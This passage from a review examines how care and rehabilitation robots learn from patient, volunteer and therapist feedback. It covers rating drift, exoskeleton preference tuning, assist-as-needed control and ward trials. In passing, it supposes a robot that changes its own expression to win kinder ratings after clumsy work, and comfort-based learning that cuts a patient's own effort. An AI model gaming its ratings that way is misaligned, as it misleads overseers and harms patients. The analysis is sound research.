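In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to check a simulated program that drew boxes around objects in photographs. The program's accuracy stayed constant, but participants in every group thought it was getting worse. Those who redrew the faulty boxes judged it less accurate and trusted it less than those who only marked answers right or wrong. Whether participants believed the program was learning from them made no significant difference to either judgement.

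The researchers then switched to a more subjective task, choosing the words that best show what a text is about. This time participants thought the program was improving, although it again had not changed, and correcting it did not lower their opinion of it. These experiments did not involve a robot, and participants judged overall accuracy rather than single actions. Still, because ratings drifted down in one task and up in the other, it would be hard to correct for the drift by a standard amount. A nurse who keeps moving a robot away from a drip stand may come to think it worse than it is, while a patient adjusting its tone of voice may think it is improving when it isn't.

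People can also have good reason to change their ratings. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind people used a guide robot over three weeks and became markedly more willing to let it ask bystanders to move or help. The reported statistics suggest that only about six people took part, and some of their other answers shifted with the day's circumstances, such as larger crowds. But the robot was meant for people like them, and they had learned something about it. Software that treated either their early or their later answers as errors would discard a real preference.

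### Turning scores into comparisons or ranks

Ji and Chen's remedy for drift is to compare only scores given close together. If a score is the behaviour's value plus the rater's current leniency, then

score₁ − score₂ = (value₁ − value₂) + (leniency₁ − leniency₂)

and over a few seconds the last bracket should be close to zero. Their software takes ten consecutive clips, about five seconds of rating, and forms all 45 possible pairs. In each pair the clip with the higher score counts as preferred, unless the two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, in which case the pair is a tie. A model of each rater's preferences, trained on these pairs, then takes over and supplies the reward after the person has left.

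With the 15 raters who had done best on cognitive tests, this method did better in all three tasks than the earlier method of learning directly from the scores. With all 50 raters, it did slightly worse than the earlier method in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen improved the results by letting all 50 preference models vote on each pair and using the share of votes as the label. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, the voting version outperformed a reward written by experts.

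Voting reduces the effect of individual quirks but, for the reasons the theory gives, doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. These raters produced about two scores a second, whereas a patient who taps a screen once after each session never gives two scores within five seconds to compare. Widening the window to a week would bring back the drift. A comparison also cannot show that both options were bad.

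In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) argue for keeping ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Their method, R4, uses the order of the grades without assuming that the steps between them are equal. It draws one clip from each grade, predicts a total reward for each clip and ranks the predictions. Training then pushes the mean squared difference between rank and grade towards zero. For example, if people graded three clips 1, 2 and 0 and the software ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

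Most tests of R4 used artificial ratings. In one test with human ratings, eight people each gave 100 ratings to clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target, a simulated hopping robot, or both. They chose how many grades to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some used a grade only once, and people often gave different grades to clips with similar scores on the task's built-in reward. Software trained with R4 still learned faster and performed better than software trained with an earlier rating method, and it did only slightly worse than with artificial ratings derived from the built-in reward.

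That is encouraging, particularly as Kharyal and colleagues cite a review showing that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms from 2012 to 2024 on anyone but themselves. But the eight people rated a fixed set of clips, and the mathematical guarantees for R4 assume ratings without noise. If a patient in her third week rates as "neutral" what she would have rated "good" in her first, the ranks will be wrong no matter how carefully the software handles them.

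### Asking for ratings, or waiting for them

Someone also has to decide when people rate the robot. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) studied this at the German Aerospace Center in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, first reviewing the field and then running an experiment. They were mainly interested in factory robots, but seven of the studies they reviewed concerned assistance or care.

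The review searched one database for work published between 2020 and 2025 and found 199 records. It kept 20 studies, all of which trained a robot on feedback from real people and measured effects on both the robot and the person. Ten were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. Five were larger, but their participants did not represent the people the robots were meant for.

Going by the review's citations, eight of the 20 studies counted how many ratings people gave, two looked at whether the ratings were correct, and one looked at their timing. Five measured satisfaction, and only one measured whether people felt safe. The review may have missed studies listed in other databases, and it left out those that measured effects in one direction only. Within these limits, it suggests that researchers have paid more attention to how many ratings people give than to whether those ratings are valid.

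In the experiment, participants stood in a virtual-reality workshop and sorted the contents of crates by colour while a humanoid robot brought and removed the crates, crossing the paths of two other robots. They judged its behaviour by answering one question, "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?", with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One group could open the question whenever they liked. For the other group, it appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes, and participants then filled in questionnaires on how safe they had felt, how much control they had, and how demanding the work was.

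Of the 48 people who finished, the researchers excluded four because they had given no feedback. That left 23 in the volunteering group and 21 in the prompted group, all recruited inside the institute, with an average age of 33. Prompting produced more ratings, about nine per person compared with five, with no clear increase in workload. It also produced a higher share of positive ratings, 93% compared with 78% in the volunteering group.

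Volunteered ratings matched questionnaire answers about feeling safe more closely than prompted ratings did. By the statistical model's central estimates, a one-unit increase in normalised perceived safety nearly tripled the odds of a thumbs-up among participants who volunteered ratings and raised them by about 7% among those who were prompted. The difference between the two groups' slopes was 1.0 (95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.9), so the true difference could be slight or very large.

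This may be partly because the prompt arrived just after a crate was finished, when people were pleased with the work. Approval was also 93%, so the ratings had little variation that could correlate with other measures.

**Physical safety.** The researchers based their threat score on time to collision, the time until two bodies would meet if both kept moving as they were. The score was the inverse of this time, so two seconds gives 0.5 and half a second gives 2. They recorded the highest score in the five seconds before each rating. The difference between the groups in how ratings followed the threat to the participant was 0.16, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.35. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment did not establish a difference.

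Coroiu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that volunteered ratings were more sensitive to safety violations, but their table doesn't support this. As the threat rose, approval fell slightly in the prompted group (a slope of −0.11), while among volunteers the slope works out at about +0.05, which is nearly flat and, if anything, in the wrong direction. Neither group's ratings reliably reflected how close the robot came. In fairness to the participants, the robot stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always "sufficient" to prevent a collision.

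If a robot is meant to learn what makes people feel safe, the experiment gives its designer some reason to let them give feedback when they choose. It does not support using either kind of rating to measure collision risk, which the robot's sensors can record directly.

Even when a person responds quickly, the robot has to link the feedback to the right action. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay between an event and a person's feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their wheeled robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made 6 to 24 more decisions by the time the feedback arrived. Their algorithm, COACH, credits feedback to actions a set number of steps back and spreads it over the actions before them. The number of steps has to suit the person giving the feedback.

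### Whether a cute robot gets kinder ratings

Several robots now interacting with patients are designed to look appealing, including Norbert, which has a teddy bear's face. If people rate such a robot leniently, it might learn less from its failures.

In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) tested this with 14 people and a robot that had to pick up a soft toy and put it in a marked place. A tablet gave the robot one of two faces, with either large eyes set low, like a baby's, or small eyes set high. Each participant watched four recordings with each face, two of successes and two of failures, and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove as each recording played.

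The cute robot's face scored 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness and the other robot's scored 2.8, as intended. On average, participants gave the cute robot 2.65 positive ratings for every negative one, compared with 1.71 for the other. But this difference could be due to chance. The p-value was 0.061 on a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the expected direction, and would be about 0.12 on the usual two-sided test. The results justify running a larger study.

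More strikingly, participants were lenient towards both robots. Half of the recordings showed failures, yet approval clearly outnumbered disapproval even for the plain face, and some participants made remarks like the robot "is trying his best". They may have been approving the good moments in a failed attempt. Eggers and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Knox and Stone in which 17% of participants kept praising a program that was playing Tetris terribly.

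If people raised all their ratings equally out of kindness, the robot's options would still be ranked correctly, but extra forgiveness for failures would slow its learning. The worst case is a robot that can change its own expression, because it could raise its ratings by looking sweet after a clumsy transfer. Eggers and colleagues kept each face fixed, so their experiment didn't test this.

### Nurses and therapists as teachers

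Staff might teach a robot by demonstration instead of rating it, and they then need to judge what it has learned. A therapist who guides a robot arm through one movement may assume it can repeat the movement with a different cup on a different table.

Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, designed a study of exactly this. It recruits people who look after older adults, among them doctors, nurses, physical and occupational therapists, relatives and neighbours, none with a background in robotics or computer science. They teach a pair of robot arms household tasks in a real house at the Georgia Institute of Technology, by moving the arms through each skill. The full programme takes three visits:

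1. Participants plan how to split tasks into skills, compare their plans with an expert's on video, and practise teaching the robot.
2. They teach further tasks while the system comments on their plans and shows them what the robot has learned.
3. They invent tasks of their own and teach those, with the same help.

A second group skips the first visit so that the researchers can see whether the training helps. They test judgement by comparing how well participants think the robot performs with how well it actually performs. If a nurse expects it to complete 90% of a task and it completes 50%, her error is 40 percentage points. The publication is a plan without results, so it is not yet known how well care providers predict the robot's performance.

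*Teaching the Teacher* (Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues, 2026), a completed experiment by several of the same researchers, had people teach a robot to set a table and mix potting soil. All of them could have the real arm replay what it had learned. Some also received an AI model's comments on their plans and demonstrations, some wore a headset that showed a simulated robot carrying out the skill on up to four objects at once, and some had both. Having both improved the robot's performance on taught and new tasks and made people's predictions of what it could do more accurate. The AI model's comments on the demonstrations did not help people teach.

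The benefit of seeing the skill applied to other objects fits an older result. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) found that people misjudged what a learner had picked up, and that replaying the cases they had just demonstrated barely improved their teaching. They needed to see how it handled cases they had not shown it. This suggests that a therapist's approval after watching the robot repeat her demonstration is weak evidence that it will work with the next patient.

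### From volunteers to patients

These experiments can show that people can make errors even under easy conditions. The workers who scored the dog had a simple task with nothing at stake, and the dog's past still changed their ratings. There is no obvious reason why pain or a bad night's sleep would make people more consistent. The experiments can't establish how large the errors would be in a hospital. They can't establish the direction either, since Honeycutt and colleagues found that healthy people's ratings drifted in opposite directions depending on the task.

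Some of the remedies require abilities that patients may lack. Ji and Chen's simpler method worked best with the raters who scored highest on cognitive tests, but some patients on a ward are sedated or confused. Volunteering a rating takes initiative and a working hand. Four people in the virtual workshop gave no feedback, and the researchers could leave them out of the analysis, but a robot on a ward will keep treating silent patients according to other patients' feedback. Software designed for replies within 0.8 seconds could attribute a slow patient's "ouch" to the robot's next action. Kharyal and colleagues' participants rated the workload of grading clips at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, but this is weak evidence of how demanding patients would find grading their own physiotherapy.

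Volunteers in these rating experiments also had little to fear from the robot. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people from a university pool corrected a robot arm that they saw only in simulation, because some of the methods under test made it move erratically. Using simulation was the right decision, but it removed the physical danger that a patient would be reacting to. A patient whose weight is on the robot may rate it out of relief or fear, or may not want to offend the staff who brought it. Only trials on real wards can test whether this happens.

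The experiments checked the accuracy of ratings against a game score, a known route or a questionnaire. None followed participants' health, so they can reveal inconsistent ratings but not whether a patient's rating tracks her recovery.

Illness may even change how patients use the rating scale. Kharyal and colleagues connect their raters' changing standards with "response shift", a term from research on fatigue and quality of life for how people revise their internal standards over time. A patient who has spent a month in pain may call a pull on her shoulder mild when she would have called it severe on the day she arrived. If her scores for the robot rise over that month, the robot may have become gentler, or she may have become used to it. One way to tell which is to repeat a fixed, harmless movement every few days and see whether her rating of it also changes.

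## Rehabilitation robots that learn from wearers and therapists

An exoskeleton is a powered frame that straps to a person's legs or arms and moves with or for them. Researchers have built several that adjust themselves to the wearer's preferences, but the wearers in those experiments were healthy volunteers, not patients. When robots have learned from work with patients, therapists have usually taught them.

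### Asking which gait was better

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, introduced an algorithm called CoSpar and tried it on Atalante, a leg exoskeleton for people who have difficulty walking. Atalante's 12 motorised joints do the walking. People find it hard to put a number on a gait that a machine performs for them, so the researchers asked for choices instead:

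1. The exoskeleton walks with one gait, then with another. In the first experiment the gaits differed only in step length, with 15 options between 8 and 18 centimetres.
2. The wearer says which of the two she liked better, or that she has no preference. She can also ask for a longer or shorter step, which the software records as a preference for the step she asked for over the one she just had.
3. The software updates its estimate of how much she likes each step length. It assumes that she likes similar steps about equally, so if she prefers 14 centimetres to 10, its estimates for 13 and 15 rise as well.
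4. The software picks the next gait. Many different curves of liking could fit her answers so far, so it draws one of them at random and tries the step length at its peak. Early on the curves differ widely and the software experiments. Later they agree, and it stays near her favourite.

The update in step 3 depends on a formula for how likely the wearer is to choose gait A over gait B:

P(A over B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 × σ))

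Here f is how much she likes a gait, which is hidden, σ is the size of her random errors, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If she likes both gaits equally, the probability that she chooses A is 50%. If she likes A more by σ, it is 76%. One odd answer therefore shifts the estimate but doesn't overturn it.

This formula accounts only for random error, so if a wearer consistently favors gaits that take less effort, the software treats this as her true preference.

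Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits, and the software estimated how much they liked different step lengths. The researchers then had each wearer rank the step lengths with the highest, average and lowest estimates, without knowing which was which. All three people's rankings matched the software's. This would happen by chance only once in 216 attempts, so the software had clearly learned something about their preferences. But telling the best gait from the worst is an easy test, and the rankings do not show whether the chosen step was better than one a centimetre shorter.

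A later version, LineCoSpar, adjusted six features of the gait: step length, duration, width and height, and two tilts of the pelvis. Ten options for each feature would give a million gaits, too many to estimate at once. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had the software draw a random line in each round through the gait it currently rated best, and consider only the gaits on that line and those it already had feedback on.

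Six able-bodied people with no experience of exoskeletons each tried 30 gaits. Then, without telling them, the researchers compared the gait the software had rated best for each person with four random gaits. Four people preferred the top-rated gait every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one preferred it only once.

Overall, the favourite won 20 of 24 comparisons, or 83%. If that were everyone's true rate, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one of six people would score one in four or lower. The sixth person's result could therefore be bad luck, or the method could have failed for that person. A hospital that looked only at the average would not notice such a patient.

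The most recent of these studies reached its answer in fewer rounds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, worked with a 3.8-kilogram hip exoskeleton that helps people who are walking for themselves. Six numbers set the timing and strength of its push during each stride. The software scores every candidate setting as

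estimated liking + bonus for uncertainty

and picks two for the wearer to compare. It uses a larger bonus to choose one of them, which favours settings it knows little about, and a smaller bonus for the other, which favours settings she probably likes. Both bonuses shrink from round to round. If she feels no difference, the software records one vote for each setting.

Five healthy people aged 23 to 27, all familiar with the device, did 20 rounds at each of three walking speeds. In later comparisons, they chose the optimised setting over a random one 90.7% of the time. They chose the random setting more often when it resembled the optimised one, as one would expect if they were answering sensibly. A session, including the comparisons, took about 21 minutes on average.

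In all three studies, the person who trained the software also judged the result, so the checks could show only that the software had learned that person's preferences. The engineers had also removed the dangerous options in advance, so no wearer had to choose between a pleasant gait and a safe one. Atalante's gaits came from a library computed to be stable, and Liu and colleagues kept every setting within preset limits.

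### How steady the preferences are

Preference learning works only if people give much the same answer when asked again. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, tested this with exoskeletons on both ankles. According to Exoskeleton Report's *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings* (2022), the study had 24 participants, none of them disabled. They walked on a treadmill and touched points on a blank grid on a tablet. One direction on the grid changed the strength of the exoskeletons' push and the other changed its timing, but nobody told the participants this, so they had to choose by feel.

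The University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* reports that first-time users took an average of about 1 minute 45 seconds to choose a setting. Ingraham said the team was surprised by how precisely people could identify their preferences. Height and weight, which experts often use to tune such devices, had no effect on the preferred settings.

These preferences also changed. First-time users wanted more help as they gained experience during the experiment, and experienced exoskeleton users wanted much more help than beginners did. A wearer can therefore be consistent over a few minutes and still want something different a week later. CoSpar and its successors treat preferences as fixed during learning, a problem that Tucker and colleagues recognised but left for future work.

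Getting used to the machine can also be mistaken for liking a particular setting. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization* (Luciani, Poggensee and colleagues, 2026), ten young, unimpaired people walked in a modified Lokomat, a treadmill exoskeleton for rehabilitation that guided their legs firmly along a set path. They tried three kinds of path, one predicted from details such as their age, height and walking speed, one averaged over a database of walkers, and one taken at random from that database. Their ratings of comfort, naturalness and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the three. But they rated later trials as significantly more comfortable and natural than the first, whichever path came later.

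With only ten people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from personalised paths. The effect of order is still a concern for any robot that asks patients whether each gait was better than the last. If the software starts with short steps and moves to longer ones, a patient who is getting used to the machine will keep answering yes, and the software will record a preference for long steps. A therapist could check for this by repeating an early gait near the end and seeing whether the patient now rates it better than the one before.

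Some developers save time by starting from other people's preferences. *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023) tuned four settings using wearers' choices between paired options, and ASME's *Personalizing Assistance for Exoskeletons Matches User Need* reports that 14 people took part. The software had already learned from earlier choices, according to Liu and colleagues, who warn that such a model may not transfer well from one person to another. In the LineCoSpar study, for instance, one of the six wearers, unlike the others, favoured gaits that kept the body's weight steadily over the feet. A patient with poor balance might well be more like that wearer than the others.

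### Liking and measured benefit

A wearer's preference would be more useful to a hospital if it tracked something measurable. The usual measure for an exoskeleton is the energy a person spends walking, which people sense poorly. *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* found that energy use has to change by about 22.7% before an average person reliably notices. Exoskeletons of the past decade typically saved about 9.6%. The study estimates that an average wearer would notice a change of that size 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

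An accuracy of 61% means an error rate of 39%, which gives a signal of 1 − 2 × 0.39 = 0.22 in the earlier calculation for a rater who makes random mistakes. A wearer who judged by energy alone would need more than 50 independent comparisons for the majority of her answers to have a 95% chance of being right. Liu and colleagues' wearers made 20, and the settings they compared probably differed less than wearing an exoskeleton differs from not wearing one.

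The settings that people liked did save energy, however. The savings in Liu and colleagues' study depend heavily on the comparison:

| Walking | Saving against the device worn but switched off | Saving against no device |
|---|---|---|
| Treadmill, 0.6 m/s | 14.5% | 8.6% |
| Treadmill, 1.0 m/s | 14.6% | 9.3% |
| Treadmill, 1.4 m/s | 15.4% | 13.0% |
| Outdoors, 800 metres | 8.6% | 4.5% |

The study's summary gives the treadmill figures from the first column and calls the comparison "unassisted walking". The second column is the relevant one for a patient deciding whether to wear the device, because part of the saving in the first column only offsets the effort of carrying the machine. Only two or three people took part in these measurements.

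Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, examined whether people use less energy at the settings they prefer. Eleven healthy people used a thumbstick to adjust the timing of a hip exoskeleton's push until it felt right, which took about 11 minutes on average. With their chosen settings, they used 16.6% less energy than when wearing the device without power and, by the researchers' estimate, 13.1% less than when wearing no device.

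The researchers then shifted the preferred timings earlier or later by up to 8% of a stride. The shifts made no significant difference to energy use, though they should have increased it if wearers had been choosing the timings that minimized it. In all but two of the shifted conditions, the energy saving was statistically equivalent to the saving at the preferred timings, within a margin of five percentage points. Yet the timings that different people preferred varied by up to 22.5% of a stride. Energy use does not seem to explain why each person chose the timing she did, and Schäfer and colleagues suggest that comfort played a part.

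Nearby settings that nobody had chosen saved about as much, which also weakens any claim that the wearers' judgement produced the saving. The researchers had picked sensible starting values and fixed the maximum push, and those decisions may account for most of the saving.

Energy measurements can't be used even as a check with the Atalante exoskeleton. Tucker and colleagues recorded wearers' energy use but found that it didn't indicate their preferences, because wearers don't have to make any effort to walk.

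### When help replaces effort

For a healthy walker, saving effort is the point of the device. For someone relearning to walk after a stroke, the effort may be the treatment. Many rehabilitation robots therefore follow a principle called assist-as-needed, which means that the robot gives only the help the patient cannot do without. A simple version adjusts the help after every attempt:

next help = (1 − a) × present help + g × error

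The error is how far the movement fell short, and g sets how strongly the robot responds to it. The robot withdraws a fraction a of its help each time. Help shrinks when the patient completes the movement and grows when she falls short.

The withdrawal matters because patients adjust as well. When a movement succeeds, people tend to put in a little less next time, which rehabilitation researchers call slacking. Suppose the patient follows the same kind of rule and eases off by a fraction b after each attempt:

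next effort = (1 − b) × present effort + g × error

Once the robot's help and the patient's effort have settled, a × help and b × effort each equal g × error, so effort divided by help equals a/b. If a patient eases off by 5% each time and the robot withdraws 10% of its help, her effort is twice the robot's help and she does about 67% of the work. If the robot withdraws only 2%, she does about 29%.

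These numbers are invented and real patients are less regular, but the model shows how ratings could do harm. Suppose the robot learns from comfort ratings how quickly to withdraw help, and patients find slow withdrawal more comfortable. As the robot learns to withdraw help more slowly, the ratings improve, but the patient's share of the work falls from 67% to 29%. The movement also becomes more accurate because the robot supplies more of the force, so someone watching the ratings and the movement would see both improve. The invented standing-up example has the same conflict, but here the patient's own effort also changes as the robot's behavior changes.

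Experiments with healthy wearers support parts of this picture. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants used their thigh muscles less with the settings they preferred than when walking without the device. The reduction over a full stride ranged from 6.7% at the slowest speed to 31.5% at the fastest. Two participants' muscles worked about 20% harder with random settings than with the preferred ones.

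Ingraham and colleagues found that wearers wanted more help as they gained experience, which is more worrying in rehabilitation because assist-as-needed requires help to fall as a patient recovers. If patients behave like those volunteers, a robot that follows their preferences would move further and further from what the therapist wants. But the volunteers were healthy and had nothing to recover, and a patient who is eager to walk unaided might ask for less help. The studies of wearers' preferences cannot show whether patients more often want more help or less.

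Schäfer and colleagues' design contains a possible compromise, although they did not intend it as one. Wearers could change when the push came but not its maximum strength, which stayed at 12 newton-metres. Similarly, a therapist could decide how much help a patient gets and let the patient's preferences set the timing.

### What patients report about these machines

Patients have rated rehabilitation robots that did not learn from the ratings. *Hybrid brain/neural interface and autonomous vision-guided whole-arm exoskeleton control* compared an exoskeleton that moved the patient's own arm with a separate robot arm. Patients with various conditions controlled both devices through brain signals recorded from the scalp. By the study's measures, they controlled the exoskeleton more fluently and reliably, but on a workload questionnaire they rated the separate arm as less physically demanding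 and thought they had performed better with it.

The group was small and mixed, and the researchers do not consider either result conclusive. Still, the patients' judgments of their own performance conflicted with the measurements. They also gave the device that moved their own arm a lower rating because it was physically demanding, though that demand might be useful in rehabilitation, which the study did not test.

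A patient's preference between two gaits can also reflect more than comfort. *Acceptance of Assistive Technology by Users with Motor Disabilities*, a review covering people with spinal cord or brain injuries, lists questions that researchers have asked about assistive devices, including whether people felt comfortable and safe, and whether they feared falling, a mechanical breakdown, skin wounds from pressure, worse nerve pain or a drop in blood pressure. A single choice between gait A and gait B combines all of these concerns. A patient who prefers short steps may find them comfortable or may be afraid of falling, and a therapist would respond differently to each.

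Some injuries also take away the sensation that comfort ratings rely on. A healthy volunteer notices a strap that rubs, but a person with no feeling in her legs may not notice until there is a wound. Even an honest rating of the gait would not show whether the strap was damaging her skin.

These are reasons to expect patients' preferences to differ from those of volunteers, and Tucker and colleagues expected this of people with paraplegia. Researchers have been slow to test it. Even *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work published up to October 2026, concentrates on walking assistance for healthy adults and includes rehabilitation methods only where they also apply to such assistance.

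### Therapists as teachers

A therapist sees many patients and knows what an exercise is for, so she may teach the robot better than the person wearing it can. In *Introducing CARESSER*, Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022) tested this with 22 older adults who had mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment and attended a day-care centre. The participants did memory and attention exercises on a physical board. A human or robot helper could offer different levels of assistance, from encouragement to clues.

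The robot learned in stages:

1. The researchers watched a therapist at work and sorted her assistance into levels.
2. The therapist helped each patient through the exercises using those levels, while the researchers recorded her actions and the patient's performance.
3. The therapist also described each patient's cognitive abilities. The software combined this with the recordings to build a simulated version of the patient, which produced further practice data.
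4. The software worked out a reward that would explain the therapist's choices, and derived from it a policy for that patient.
5. The robot ran the exercises by itself, and the software updated its model of the patient after each session.

Step 4 is called inverse reinforcement learning because the software works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. For example, if a therapist always waits for a second mistake before giving a clue, the software can infer that the therapist values the patient's unaided attempts. Nobody has to write a formula for good assistance, and the therapist does not have to score the robot.

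Andriella and colleagues avoided scores because an expert who rates a robot changes her strategy as the robot changes, which makes her ratings inconsistent, much as in the experiments with the cartoon dog. Rating also takes time. They describe an earlier system called SPARC, tested with 75 participants, in which an expert had full control of the robot while it learned. SPARC improved children's learning, but its developers could not show that it reduced the expert's workload.

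In the trial of CARESSER, the robot's assistance eventually matched the therapist's preferences, and patients' performance was steadier with the robot than it had been with the therapist. The researchers wanted steady performance because they followed a theory that people learn best when a task is neither too easy nor too hard.

These results are encouraging for a robot that worked with real patients and no hidden operator, but they are limited. The robot's assistance matched the therapist's preferences, which is evidence that it learned what she taught. If she helped too soon, the robot would have learned to do the same. The patients met the therapist before the robot, so practice may have steadied their performance. A robot can also keep performance steady by giving more clues as a patient gets worse, so the exercises would look the same from week to week while the patient's memory declined.

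Robots can also learn from the forces that therapists apply, as a 2026 model did using data from therapists working with eight stroke patients. Force recordings capture timing and strength that a therapist might find hard to describe, and they are more specific than a rating because each push is tied to a moment and a joint. But they also reflect the therapist's habits and fatigue. If the model's forces match the therapist's, that is evidence that it imitates her well, but finding out whether those forces helped the patients requires measuring their walking. Eight patients is also a small sample, given how differently strokes affect people.

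A 2025 method learns from therapists' corrections instead. This takes less work from the therapist because she steps in only when something is wrong, but the software still has to infer what it means when she doesn't.

### Practitioners and simulations in place of patients

Training a robot on sick people is slow and can hurt them, so developers look for substitutes, such as the simulated patients in CARESSER. The software could make its early mistakes on these simulations, which were built from each patient's recorded sessions and so resembled particular people rather than an average patient. But the therapist's opinion went into both the simulation and the demonstrations. If she underestimated a patient's memory, the simulated patient would be too forgetful and the software would learn to give the real one too many clues. Real sessions could eventually correct this, provided that the robot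 sometimes held back a clue to see what the patient could do.

Andriella and colleagues set out to compare the simulator's estimates with patients' actual performance. Every substitute for patients needs this kind of check, because a simulated patient can behave plausibly and still behave differently from the real one.

In 2025, developers trained a physiotherapy robot on 33 practitioners who acted as patients. Practitioners have handled many patients with stiff shoulders or weak legs, so they can probably imitate how those patients move better than student volunteers could. They can also stop the robot when it does something a therapist never would.

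Healthy practitioners who act as patients are less suited to showing what a patient feels. A practitioner who pretends that her shoulder is stiff can relax it the moment the robot pushes too hard, while a patient's muscle may go into spasm. The movement doesn't hurt her, so she has to guess when a patient would complain. She also knows how the exercise should go and may follow the robot without meaning to, which makes it look more skilful than it is. And 33 people from one profession may share the same mistaken idea of a typical patient.

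Developers have also built simulated patients from language models, which can produce thousands of complaints, questions and refusals at little cost. This is a sensible way to find a talking robot's bad answers before a patient hears them, but it is a much weaker test of a robot that touches people. A language model can write "that hurts" believably, but it has no body, so its response depends on how people write about pain rather than on how hard the robot pulled. A robot trained on its ratings would learn what sounds acceptable. Developers could reasonably use such simulations to discover failures, but they would still need measurements from patients before claiming that the robot is gentle.

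### Agreement within one point

When patients cannot easily judge a robot, developers often ask clinicians to check it. Three clinicians did this for a 2026 system for users with paralysis. They were blinded, which is good practice because it keeps raters from knowing things that could sway them. The reported agreement was 93.3%, but this counted any two scores within one point of each other on a five-point scale as agreeing.

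Counting scores within one point of each other as agreement is generous. A score of 4 agrees with 3, 4 and 5, so a rater who always answers 4 without looking agrees with everyone who never goes below 3. Two raters who pick from the five scores at random, with equal chances, would agree 52% of the time, because 13 of the 25 possible pairs are within one point.

Real scores tend to bunch together, which makes chance agreement even higher. In an invented example, each rater gives a 3 in one-sixth of cases, a 5 in one-fifth and a 4 in the rest. If both assign these scores at random, without looking at the robot, they differ by more than one point only when one gives a 3 and the other a 5. The chance of that is 2 × 1/6 × 1/5, or 6.7%, so they would agree within one point 93.3% of the time.

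Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters used all five scores equally often, 93.3% agreement would give (0.933 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.86, which is very good. With the bunched scores, it would give zero. To tell these cases apart, a reader also needs to know how often each score occurred.

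The tolerance also hides the differences that a learning robot most needs. If one way of moving a paralysed arm deserves a 3 and another deserves a 4, a rater could reverse the two scores and still count as agreeing on both. A robot that learned from those scores would choose the worse movement. A harder test would show clinicians pairs of movements, one safe and one known to strain a joint, and count how often each clinician picked the safe one.

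## Ward trials that compare patients' ratings with what was recorded

Researchers can film a robot at work on a ward and then ask the patient how it went, which gives them a record and a rating of the same event. Six trials published since 2020 did at least part of this. None of the published accounts describes a robot that learned from the ratings. A person operated the robot in two trials, and only engineers changed how it worked in the other four. The trials can therefore show how patients rate a real robot at the bedside, but not how the robot would have changed in response to those ratings.

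### Florence in Singapore

*An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2024) studied a humanoid robot called Florence on a general medicine ward of Alexandra Hospital between October 2021 and July 2022. Florence drove itself through the ward and found patients by recognising their faces. To measure vital signs, it held out an extending platform with an oximeter, a sensor that fits over a finger. It also delivered medicines and small items such as refreshments.

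Sixty-seven patients each tried the robot, Florence, once. One camera near its screen filmed their faces, and another at the bedside filmed the whole encounter. Three research assistants went through 390 videos and noted what patients said, did and looked at. They coded the first 60 videos twice to make sure they interpreted them the same way. Afterwards, 53 of the patients answered a survey in an interview lasting about half an hour. Eleven nurses who had worked with Florence discussed it in three focus groups.

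| What patients answered | What the videos showed or nurses described |
|---|---|
| 94% found the robot easy to interact with | The oximeter did not fit the finger for 60% of patients |
| 83% were confident that it could do its tasks well | Half had to give their pain score at least twice before the robot registered it correctly |
| They rated their comfort at 8.1 out of 10 on average | Patients visibly strained to reach the robot when it stopped too far from the bed |
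| 72% believed it was not prone to accidents | It braked suddenly and tipped slightly when a nurse stood in its way |

The two columns cover slightly different groups, because 14 patients did not complete the survey. If the 60% refers to all 67 patients, about 40 had trouble with the oximeter, and at least 26 of those completed the survey. Only about three respondents did not call the robot easy. Even if all three had trouble with the oximeter, at least 23 of the 26 (88%) still called the robot easy.

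Their answers could still be true, because the question covered all of Florence's jobs and the deliveries went well. The patients also had criticisms. Half reported long waits, which they blamed on navigation errors and failures to detect faces. Some worried that the robot would dispense the wrong medicine or mistake one patient for another, and only half trusted it to work without a nurse.

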